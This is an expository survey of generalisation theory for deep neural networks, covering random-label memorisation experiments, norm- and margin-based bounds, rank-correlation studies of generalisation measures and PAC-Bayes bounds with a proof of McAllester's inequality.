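The constant $\gamma>0$ must be fixed in advance. For $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$ and $\delta=0.05$ the last factor is about 3.9, which is modest given that the method replaces a worst case over all samples with a search around the observed one. The method needs no convexity or smoothness, only a certified region of finite size. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than other computed bounds that come with a proof. Their largest experiments train only the classification head of a language model, the small final part that turns its internal representation into a label. The theorem also still bounds the average gap over samples, not the gap of the one model that training produced.

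## Networks that fit random labels (2016)

A bound above 1 may only mean that its proof was loose. The union bound counts every setting of the weights, but training might reach only a small, well-behaved subset, and a sharper theorem about that subset could give a useful bound. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained standard image networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels, and the networks learned almost all of the labels.

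### Wider networks that predict better

Earlier experiments had already suggested that the number of weights is a poor guide to overfitting. For *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro trained networks with one hidden layer on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They shrank every image to 100 pixels and made the hidden layer wider and wider.

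On MNIST, 32 hidden units, or about 3,500 weights, were enough to fit all 50,000 training digits. The test error kept falling as the network grew beyond that size, and it did not rise even when there were more weights than examples, although there was no penalty on the weights. The classical account predicts the opposite, because the extra units could not reduce the training error and could only add capacity. In an experiment with 2,000 training examples, Neyshabur and colleagues changed 5% of the labels at random, and the test error still fell with width after the network had fitted all the labels.

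They concluded that something other than size limits the capacity of these networks, and suggested that the optimiser tends to find solutions that are simple in some sense, perhaps ones with small weights. This left open whether training could reach complicated solutions at all.

### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained scaled-down versions of Inception and Alexnet, two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. They also trained fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. Each network had at least 1.2 million weights, or 24 per training image.

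Zhang et al. trained each network twice with the same settings, once on the true labels and once on labels drawn uniformly from the ten classes. The table gives the accuracies without explicit regularisation. The network in the second row was trained without batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training.

| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
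|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100% / 82.00% | 100% / 10.12% |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

The small Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 14 percentage points on the true labels and about 90 on the random ones, with the same architecture, optimiser and photographs. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor, and Zhang and colleagues did not have to adjust the step sizes.

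They also damaged the images and kept the true labels. In one version they shuffled the pixels of every image the same way, in another they shuffled each image differently, and in a third they replaced the pixels with Gaussian noise. The Inception network fitted the training set in every case. It fitted the individually shuffled images and the noise sooner than it fitted random labels on real photographs, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of dogs do.

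Zhang and colleagues also replaced each label with a random one with probability $p$, varying $p$ from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level, while the test error rose steadily to 90% as $p$ increased. So at intermediate levels, a network can memorise the wrong labels and still learn something from the correct ones.

The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The full-sized Inception V3 network, trained on random labels, gave the assigned label for 95.2% of these photographs. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing.

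### Switching regularisation on and off

Regularisation is any device that discourages a model from fitting noise. Even if the bare architecture is too rich, regularisation might confine training to a simpler class of functions. Zhang and colleagues tested weight decay, which penalises large weights, and data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images. On ImageNet they also tested dropout, which switches off random units during training.

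On CIFAR-10, regularisation made only a modest difference to test accuracy on true labels. With random cropping and weight decay, Inception reached 89.05% and Alexnet 81.22%. With neither, they reached 85.75% and 76.07%. Most of the networks still memorised random labels when trained with weight decay, and Inception and the network with three hidden layers fitted 100% of them. With data augmentation, Inception fitted more than 99% of the random labels after longer training. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation.

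The ImageNet results are less clear-cut. Without regularisation, test accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew from about 14 points to about 40. A network that picks the right one of 1,000 classes 60% of the time has generalised, but regularisation made the gap much smaller.

Alexnet with weight decay was an exception on CIFAR-10, where it failed to converge on random labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that well-tuned dropout can hinder a network from fitting noise without hurting its performance on real data. The argument below does not apply to training procedures that cannot fit random labels, but their failure does not show that the reachable class is small enough for a useful bound.

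### From memorisation to a vacuous bound

Recall that a class able to produce every labelling of the $n$ training photographs has Rademacher complexity one half, because for any random signs $\sigma_i$ some predictor errs on exactly the photographs whose sign is plus:

$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(h,z_i)=\frac{\#\{i:\sigma_i=+1\}}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal H)=\frac12 .$$

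This is the largest value possible for losses between 0 and 1, and it puts the Rademacher bound above 1 for every $n$. The true labels make no difference, because the class contains a suitable predictor whatever they are. (Zhang and colleagues apply the complexity to outputs of plus or minus one instead of losses, which makes its maximum 1.)

No experiment can try all $10^{50{,}000}$ labellings of the CIFAR-10 training set, but one random labelling is enough for a good estimate. If each label is replaced with probability $p = 5/9$ by one drawn from all ten classes, it ends up wrong with probability $0.9 \times 5/9 = 1/2$. The wrong labels then have the same distribution as the plus signs in the formula, and a network that fits such a training set achieves the supremum for that draw of signs. By McDiarmid's inequality, the value from one draw with 50,000 examples is almost certainly within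 about 0.01 of the average over all draws. The experiments with partly random labels therefore come close to measuring the Rademacher complexity directly, and they give about one half.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a network's training accuracy on random labels as an empirical proxy for its Rademacher complexity, and tracks how this accuracy changes as the network becomes wider.

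A bound over the whole weight space fails if memorising weights exist, even if training never finds them. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + D$ weights can produce any outputs on $n$ distinct $D$-dimensional inputs. The network first projects the inputs onto a line, using $D$ weights chosen so that no two inputs land on the same point. It has one hidden unit per example, with a threshold just below that example's position, so the unit outputs zero for every example further to the left. The leftmost example activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. One can therefore set the output weights from left to right, each fitting one more example without changing the outputs for the earlier ones.

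A two-layer ReLU network with 102,352 weights can represent any labelling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours. The networks in the experiment had at least eleven times as many weights.

### Why a better complexity measure would not help

The argument so far concerns one bound. A blog post, *same model, same optimizer -- different generalization* (2026), gives a short argument that applies whatever measure of complexity is used. Suppose a bound holds for every data distribution and its value $B$ depends only on the architecture, $n$ and $\delta$. It must then hold for the distribution that pairs each photograph with a label drawn uniformly from ten classes, where every predictor has population risk 0.9. A training set with random labels is an ordinary sample from this distribution, and a network that fits it has a gap of 0.9, so $B$ must be at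 least 0.9. Since $B$ does not depend on the labels, it is at least 0.9 for true labels too.

The argument does not depend on a particular measure such as VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. It also covers bounds that take the training algorithm into account, as long as they ignore the labels. Uniform stability is an example. Its constant $\beta$ is a worst case over all samples, so it is at least as large as the expected generalisation gap on any distribution. For a training procedure that memorises random labels, $\beta$ is therefore about 0.9 or more. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht co-wrote the random-label paper a year after proving the stability bound for SGD with Yoram Singer.

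Knowing the data distribution would tighten the bound, but not enough. On average over samples, the largest gap between training and test error in a class, in either direction, is at least half the class's Rademacher complexity, minus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. When the complexity is one half, some network in the class has a gap of about 0.25 or more even on correctly labelled photographs. No uniform convergence bound over that class can be smaller, although Inception's actual gap was 0.14.

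### What the experiment leaves open

A bound escapes this argument if it takes different values for the weights learned from true labels and those learned from random labels. It must be at least 0.9 for the random labels but can be small for the true ones. The sparsity bound, which gives a better guarantee to networks with few non-zero weights, is of this kind, although it helps only if training on true labels produces sparser networks. A bound can also restrict the class to the networks that training produces from correctly labelled samples. In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 republication of their paper, Zhang and colleagues turn this into a test for any proposed explanation: a quantity that is the same for true and random labels cannot be a good measure of generalisation.

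Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, point out that decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, also fit random data perfectly and yet predict well on real data, and nobody finds this mysterious. A tree trained on random labels has to put examples into leaves one by one, so it has more leaves than a tree trained on real labels. A neural network has the same number of weights in both cases, so the difference has to be found elsewhere.

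There is good evidence that networks learn real data differently from noise. Arpit and colleagues trained networks for one pass through the data from 100 random starting points. On real data, the networks consistently got some examples right and others wrong, which suggests that they pick up shared patterns first. On noise, the examples were much closer to equally difficult. Networks trained on noise also had a much larger fraction of test images near a decision boundary, where a small change to the pixels flips the predicted label. This fraction can be measured, but Arpit and colleagues did not prove a bound that uses it.

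Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, also found that networks that memorise the same random labels from different initial weights make different predictions on new images, whereas networks that generalise tend to make similar ones.

Zhang and colleagues gave reasons both for and against using weight norm to explain generalisation. In a linear model with more weights than examples, SGD started from zero converges to the interpolator with the smallest norm, even without a penalty on the norm. Minimum-norm interpolation with a Gaussian kernel, which amounts to a linear model on a very large set of features, gave only 1.2% test error on MNIST. But when they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved, so a smaller norm does not always mean better predictions.

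### The 2026 verdict

*the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective published on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, claims that this experiment arguably ended the attempt to extend statistical learning theory to networks trained with SGD and derive bounds that explain their behaviour. Its author admits that the title exaggerates, and limits the conclusion to complexity measures that depend only on the hypothesis class and on data-independent properties of the algorithm. When a reader asked what result would have favoured the classical theory, the author replied that random labels would have been impossible to fit, or would have taken perhaps 100 times as many steps as true labels. By the author's reading of the plots, they took 1.5 to 3.5 times as many.

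With that limit, the verdict is right, and the argument about the constant $B$ comes close to proving it. Some of the retrospective's other claims go too far. One is that the regularisation runs rule out explanations based on weight norms. But those runs only removed the penalty on the norm, and the linear example shows that SGD can find a solution with a small norm without a penalty. Later work on norm and margin bounds took up the further question of whether the learned norms distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones.

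A commenter on the retrospective raised the more basic objection that a standard 2014 textbook already covered PAC-Bayes bounds and non-uniform learning, where different parts of a class get different guarantees. Both avoid the problem, so a theorist in 2016 could have replied that the field only needed to find the right measure of complexity. This seems logically correct to me, but the right kind of theorem doesn't by itself give a small bound for a real network.

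The experiment also does not contradict the classical theorems. *Generalization in Deep Learning* explains that they have the form "if the complexity is small, the gap is small", which leaves open what happens when the complexity is large, and that the lower bounds for rich classes concern only worst-case distributions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) also argues that the theorems still stand but no longer explain why these networks succeed, because the networks do not meet the theorems' conditions. It cites a remark by the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin that the random-label results do not yet rule out data-dependent bounds such as margin bounds. According to the retrospective's sequel, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, the field tried data-dependent bounds next.

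## Bounds built on the norms and margins of the trained weights (2017–2020)

The random-label experiment showed that a useful bound must be larger for networks that memorise their labels than for networks that generalise. In 2017 the size of the learned weights was the natural basis for such a bound, because it was already known to control the complexity of linear predictors.

### How a bound can use a norm that training chose

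Nobody knows in advance how large the weights will become, so the usual solution is to divide $\delta$ among many classes, as the bound for sparse networks does. Take linear predictors on inputs of length at most $B$, with a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the predictor's output. The Rademacher bound for the ball of weight vectors with norm at most $r$ says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $w$ in the ball satisfies

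$$R(w)\le\hat R(w)+\frac{2rB}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Now apply this to the balls of radius $r=1,2,3,\dots$ and let the bound for radius $r$ fail with probability $\delta/(r(r+1))$. These shares add up to exactly $\delta$, so by the union bound all the statements hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. After training, find the smallest ball that contains the learned weights. Its radius is at most $\|w\|+1$, which gives, for every $w$,

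$$R(w)\le\hat R(w)+\frac{2(\|w\|+1)B}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+2\ln(\|w\|+2)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose $n=50{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$, $B=1$ and the learned weights have norm 9.5. The smallest of the balls containing them has radius 10, which gives a complexity term of 0.09. Not knowing the norm in advance raises the last term from 0.016 to 0.026. A single ball of radius 1,000, chosen in advance to be safe, would give a complexity term of 8.9.

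The final inequality still covers the whole weight space, because every weight vector lies in some ball.

### Margins and spectral norms

A classification network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Write $f_w(x)[j]$ for the score of class $j$. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others:

$$f_w(x)[y]-\max_{j\ne y}f_w(x)[j].$$

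A positive margin means a correct prediction. Margin bounds replace the training error with $\hat R_\gamma(w)$, the share of training examples whose margin is at most some threshold $\gamma>0$. Raising $\gamma$ counts more examples as errors, but it also leaves fewer distinct networks to count, because the proof can treat networks as the same when their scores differ by only a small fraction of $\gamma$.

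A large margin means little by itself. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling all the weights in each of $L$ layers multiplies every score by $2^L$ and changes no prediction. Nagarajan points out that a bound containing only the raw margin would therefore be invalid, since anyone could shrink the bound by rescaling the weights. A valid bound has to measure the margin relative to a quantity that grows with it when the weights are scaled up.

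The spectral norm $\|W\|_\sigma$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU units never increase the distance between two signals, so the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. Doubling the weights in all $L$ layers multiplies both the margin and this product by $2^L$, so their ratio stays the same.

Two other norms measure the total size of a matrix's entries. The Frobenius norm, $\|W\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The (2,1) norm, $\|W\|_{2,1}$, is the sum of the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. The 1,024 × 1,024 identity matrix has a spectral norm of 1, a Frobenius norm of 32 and a (2,1) norm of 1,024.

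### The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every margin $\gamma$ and every ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ satisfy

$$R(w)\le\hat R_\gamma(w)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_\sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\frac{\|W_i-M_i\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_\sigma}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

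Here $B$ is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the width. The factor $B\prod\|W_i\|_\sigma/\gamma$ compares the largest scores the network could produce with the margin it achieves. The sum measures how far each layer has moved from a reference matrix $M_i$, relative to the layer's spectral norm. The reference must be fixed before training, and can be zero, or the identity matrix for architectures whose layers barely change their input.

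The proof builds a finite collection of networks such that every network in a norm ball has nearly the same scores on the training inputs as some member of the collection. It approximates one layer at a time. Later layers magnify an error made in layer $i$ by at most the product of their spectral norms, so this product appears in the bound. A standard argument turns the size of the collection into a bound on the Rademacher complexity. Bartlett and colleagues then divide $\delta$ over a grid of values for the margin, the size of the inputs and two norms per layer, as in the linear example above.

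The bound depends on the number of weights only through logarithms, but it is still far too large. With the proof's constant of 72 and two logarithmic factors, the complexity term is at least about 300 times $B\prod\|W_i\|_\sigma/\gamma$ for a five-layer network with 1,024 units per layer, 50,000 examples and zero reference matrices. Since the average margin cannot exceed $\sqrt2\,B\prod\|W_i\|_\sigma$, the bound is above 1 for every setting of the weights. Getting below 1 would take at least 10 billion examples. A more careful proof could reduce the constant.

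A lower bound in the same paper shows that the product of spectral norms has to stay in the expression. The class of all ReLU networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most $r$ has Rademacher complexity at least proportional to $rB/\sqrt n$, because such networks can reproduce any linear predictor of norm about $r$. The lower bound does not include the sum over layers, so the sum may be an artefact of the upper bound's proof.

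### A second proof, by adding noise to the weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar result by analysing how much noise the weights can tolerate. They use a PAC-Bayes theorem, which bounds the average risk of randomly perturbed weights in terms of how far their distribution is from a prior chosen before seeing the data.

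Add a matrix $U_i$ to each layer, with spectral norm at most $\|W_i\|_\sigma/L$. Neyshabur and colleagues show that the vector of scores then moves by at most

$$eB\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_\sigma\;\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|U_i\|_\sigma}{\|W_i\|_\sigma},$$

where $B$ is now the largest input length. They choose Gaussian noise small enough that, with probability at least one half, no score changes by more than $\gamma/4$ on any input. The noisy network then tells us about the original one. The price in the PAC-Bayes theorem is $\|w\|^2/(2s^2)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise, so networks that tolerate more noise get a better bound. With $H$ units per layer, the result is

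$$R(w)\le\hat R_\gamma(w)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2L^2H\ln(LH)\,\prod_i\|W_i\|_\sigma^2\,\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{Ln}{\delta}}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

The factor $H\ln(LH)$ appears because a random Gaussian matrix with $H$ rows and columns has a spectral norm of order $\sqrt H$ times the size of its entries, so the noise per weight must be smaller in wider layers. One factor of $L$ accounts for noise in every layer at once. The ratio $\|W_i\|_F^2/\|W_i\|_\sigma^2$ ranges from 1, for a layer that passes on a single direction of its input, to $H$, for one that stretches all directions equally.

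The right size for the noise depends on the learned spectral norms, but the prior cannot depend on them. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore prove the bound for each value on a grid of possible norms and divide $\delta$ among the grid points. About 15 points are enough for a five-layer network trained on 50,000 examples.

They also compare their bound with the VC bound, whose numerator is of order $L^2H^2$. In the most favourable case, where $B\prod\|W_i\|_\sigma/\gamma$ is about 1, theirs is smaller if the ratio in each layer is well below $H/L$, or about 200 for five layers of 1,024 units. The weights must therefore have some structure, such as many similar units, which unstructured random matrices do not have. The favourable case is also hard to reach, because the product of spectral norms can grow quickly with depth. Ten layers of spectral norm 2 give a product of 1,024.

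Bartlett and colleagues revised their theorem by replacing a larger norm with the (2,1) norm. Both groups agree that the revised bound is never worse than the one from the noise argument, up to logarithmic factors.

### True labels against random labels

Bartlett and colleagues tested whether the quantity in their bound changes with the difficulty of the task, rather than trying to get a bound below 1. They trained AlexNet with plain SGD, without weight decay or batch normalisation, and kept all settings the same across datasets.

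Bartlett and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the product of the spectral norms closely followed the gap between test and training error, with both true and random labels, while the ordinary norm of all the weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but after they were divided by the complexity term in the bound, they were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones.

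The normalised margins also ranked other tasks sensibly by difficulty. They were much larger on MNIST, where many methods reach about 1% test error, than on CIFAR-10, and slightly smaller on MNIST with random labels than on CIFAR-10 with random labels. On CIFAR-100, which divides similar photographs into 100 classes, the margins were about the same as on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the network's test error was large. Adding weight decay barely changed the margins or the test error.

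After the random-label experiment, any explanation of generalisation must account for this behaviour. But the theorem takes the norms and margins as given, and Bartlett and colleagues note that nobody had yet proved that SGD finds networks with large normalised margins on real data.

### Bounds that grow with more data

A bound should also shrink as the training set grows, about as fast as the test error falls. Even the useless VC bound shrinks at the rate $n^{-0.5}$. Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether the two bounds above shrink this way, using versions that measure how far each layer's weights have moved from their random starting point.

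They trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, using SGD with a step size of 0.1 and one example per step. Training stopped when the network classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10. Using this rule for every $n$ makes the networks comparable and keeps the margin error at or below 0.01 when the bounds are computed with $\gamma=10$.

As the number of training examples $n$ increased, the test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, but the bounds grew as $n^{0.68}$. They grew despite being divided by $\sqrt n$, because the distance of the weights from initialisation grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$ and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$. At these rates, 16 times as much data reduces the test error by a factor of about 3.3 and increases the bounds by a factor of about 6.6.

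Nagarajan and Kolter then tested whether the bounds could be saved by replacing the ball around the initial weights with some other small region where training always ends up. But the distance between the weights learned from two independent samples, starting from the same initial weights, also grew with $n$. The same was true for two different orderings of one sample. The networks on the straight line between two such solutions all had the same test error as the endpoints, so the region of good weights is wide, and a bound that counts everything in it has to be large.

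Another hope was a larger $\gamma$. Setting it to the median training margin already concedes an error of 0.5, and the median margin grew only as $n^{0.2}$, too slowly to cancel the growth of the norms. The results for other settings are mixed:

| Setting | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batch size 1, $\gamma=10$ | $n^{-0.43}$ | $n^{0.68}$ |
| The same, with $\gamma$ at the median margin | $n^{-0.43}$ | $n^{0.48}$ |
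| Batch size 32 | $n^{-0.44}$ | $n^{-0.23}$ |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | $n^{-0.35}$ | $n^{-0.066}$ |

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that the bounds behave better with larger batches. Even with small batches of 32 examples, the bounds fall as the training set grows, at about half the rate of the test error. The growth is therefore partly due to the very noisy one-example updates. Network width did not explain the growth, since the bounds also grew at widths of 128 and 2,000. With 16,384 training examples, going from large batches to small ones raised the bounds about a hundredfold and slightly lowered the test error.

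With a squared-error loss, which has a minimum at finite weights, the distance from initialisation still grew as $n^{0.35}$ and the test loss fell as $n^{-0.38}$. The growth is therefore not specific to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the weights grow.

A subtler explanation is that networks might raise their scores only in tiny neighbourhoods of the training points. The training margins could then be much larger than the test margins even if the decision boundary were simple. Rademacher margin bounds also limit this difference in margins, so a large difference would force the bounds to be large. Nagarajan and Kolter found that the difference fell more slowly than the test error, as $n^{-0.33}$. Because it still shrank with $n$, this effect can explain only a small part of the problem.

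They repeat the experiment on their group's blog, Locus Lab, using a toy problem with two classes on concentric spheres in 100 dimensions. Three different bounds show the same pattern for a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units trained on 256 to 16,384 examples.

These experiments show that particular norms are poor measures but do not rule out a better one. Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence itself, and in the same paper they proved this for certain trained classifiers.

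### Forty measures on ten thousand networks

The test of true against random labels compares networks that learned with networks that memorised, but practitioners more often want to know which of several networks trained on the same real data will generalise best. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) studied this question in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, using more than 10,000 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of house-number photographs. They varied the batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser, and trained each network until its cross-entropy loss reached the same threshold. They then computed about 40 measures for each network, some taken from theorems and others suggested by experiments.

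They judged each measure by how well it ranked the networks, using Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$. Each pair of networks is scored $+1$ if the one with the larger measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and $-1$ if the order is reversed. $\tau$ is the average score over all pairs, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an unrelated one and $-1$ for a perfectly reversed one.

A measure can score well on $\tau$ without explaining much. Jiang and colleagues consider one that ranks networks perfectly by depth and orders networks of the same depth at random, which gets $\tau=0.36$. They therefore also computed $\tau$ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results over groups and then over the seven settings. The depth measure gets only 0.11 on this score. They used a further test, based on conditional independence, to try to separate measures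 that influence the gap from measures that only respond to the same change in settings.

Many norm-based measures did badly. When training was noisy, they were often negatively correlated with the generalisation gap, so networks with larger norms tended to generalise better. The measure based on the product of spectral norms, close to the one in Bartlett and colleagues' bound, had a very strong negative correlation. This fits the results on batch size, where noisier training increased the norms and slightly reduced the test error. The best measures overall were based on sharpness, which is how much perturbing the weights raises the training loss, and some of these were derived from PAC-Bayes bounds. Measures of gradient noise and training speed also had some predictive power.

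These results are compatible with those of Bartlett and colleagues. Fitting random labels raises the norms, so high norms can be a sign that a network has memorised its data. Among networks trained on true labels, differences in the norms mostly come from how the networks were trained. Jiang and colleagues warn that training on partly random labels changes the dataset artificially, so success on that test may not carry over to ordinary training.

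Averages can also mislead. A measure that ranks networks perfectly in nine groups out of ten and in reverse order in the tenth has an average score of 0.8. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) criticises the 2019 comparison for relying on averages and proposes judging each measure by its worst performance across settings. This standard seems right for a measure offered as an explanation of generalisation, which should not fail so completely in any setting. A measure with a good average may still help in choosing between networks, but ranking them well does not make a bound numerically tight. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* later proved that no such measure can be tight everywhere.

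### Shallow networks in 2026

Opinion of norm-based bounds for deep networks has hardly changed. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes them as generally vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation. Some cannot be computed because they contain unknown constants.

There has been more progress on networks with one hidden layer. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, start from the observation that gradient training often moves the hidden weights only a short way from their random starting values. Let $w_j$ be the incoming weights of hidden unit $j$, $w_j^{(0)}$ their starting values and $v_j$ the unit's output weight. For a network with a single output, Lei and Xie measure the movement by

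$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^{H}|v_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^{(0)}\|.$$

A unit that moves a long way adds little to $\kappa$ if its output weight is small. Earlier bounds multiplied the total movement of the hidden layer by the total size of the output layer, which is never smaller. If all the output weights are equal in size and only one of $H$ units moves, the product is $\sqrt H$ times larger than $\kappa$, or 512 times for a network with 262,144 units. With inputs of length 1, activation function $\phi$, and constants and logarithms left out, the new bound is

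$$R(w)-\hat R(w)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\|v\|}{n}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi\big(x_i^{\top}w_j^{(0)}\big)^2\right)^{1/2}+\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The first term comes from choosing output weights on top of the random initial units, and the second comes from moving those units. The theorem holds for any activation function with bounded slope.

Lei and Xie computed their bound, with all its constants, for networks trained to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart on 13,007 MNIST images or aeroplanes from cars on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They varied the width from 64 to 262,144 units on MNIST, and up to 131,072 on CIFAR-10. Their bound stayed below 1 in every case, including a network with about 268 million weights. Each of the older bounds they computed was 1 or more in at least one setting.

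A value below 1 is a weak guarantee, because with two equally common classes, random guessing already achieves an error rate of 0.5. The theorem also bounds only the generalisation gap, so the training loss must be added to bound the expected loss. The experiments keep the weights near their starting point by using batches of 256, training for at most 20 passes over the data on MNIST or 50 on CIFAR-10, and stopping early if the training error falls below 0.1. They vary the width but not the number of examples $n$, so they do not test whether the bound would shrink as fast as the test error when $n$ grows.

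## PAC-Bayes bounds for randomised networks (2017–2021)

Neyshabur and colleagues added noise to the weights only as a step towards a bound for the original network, so they had to keep the noise small, which makes the bound large. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, bounded the error rate of the noisy network itself. They obtained upper bounds of 16% to 22% for networks with up to 2.4 million weights trained on 55,000 images. To their knowledge, these were the first informative bounds computed for trained networks in the modern deep learning regime, where weights outnumber training examples.

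### Prior, posterior and divergence

A randomised network has a probability distribution $Q$ over its weights instead of one fixed setting, and it draws fresh weights from $Q$ for every prediction. Its population and empirical risks are averages over these draws:

$$R(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\,R(w),\qquad \hat R(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\,\hat R(w).$$

PAC-Bayes theory compares $Q$, called the posterior, with a second distribution $P$, called the prior. We choose the prior before seeing the sample, and can then choose the posterior in any way we like. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Bayes' rule need not connect the two distributions (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020, *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*). The prior is only a reference point. Every prior gives a valid bound, though a badly chosen one gives a large bound.

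The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the posterior is from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $Q=P$, and it grows as $Q$ concentrates on weights that are unlikely under $P$. Take a network with a million 32-bit weights, and let $P$ be uniform over all their settings. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one setting, the divergence is the natural logarithm of the number of settings, about 22.2 million, as in the union bound. If $Q$ fixes $k$ of the 32 million bits and chooses the rest uniformly at random, the divergence is $k\ln 2$.

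David McAllester proved the first bounds of this kind in the late 1990s. In the sharper form due to Andreas Maurer, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is about 9. To bring the square root down to 0.1, the divergence can be at most about 990 nats, which allows the data to fix about 1,430 bits. The number of other bits makes no difference, because the formula depends on how far the data moved the distribution over weights from one fixed in advance, and not on the size of the weight space.

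### Why the theorem holds

For weights $w$ fixed before the sample, Hoeffding's inequality makes a large gap very unlikely. Maurer's version of this fact is that, for $n\ge 8$,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,e^{g(w)}\le 2\sqrt n,\qquad g(w)=2n\big(R(w)-\hat R(w)\big)^2.$$

Now draw $w$ from the prior. Since $P$ does not depend on the sample, we can average over $w$ and over $S$ in either order, so the average of $e^{g(w)}$ over both is still at most $2\sqrt n$. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample,

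$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{g(w)}\le\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}.$$

It remains to pass from the prior to the posterior. Because the logarithm is concave, any $Q$ satisfies

$$\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{g(w)}\;\ge\;\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\Big[\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}e^{g(w)}\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\,g(w)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

The average of $g$ under $Q$ is therefore at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so $2n(R(Q)-\hat R(Q))^2$ is also at most this value, which gives McAllester's bound.

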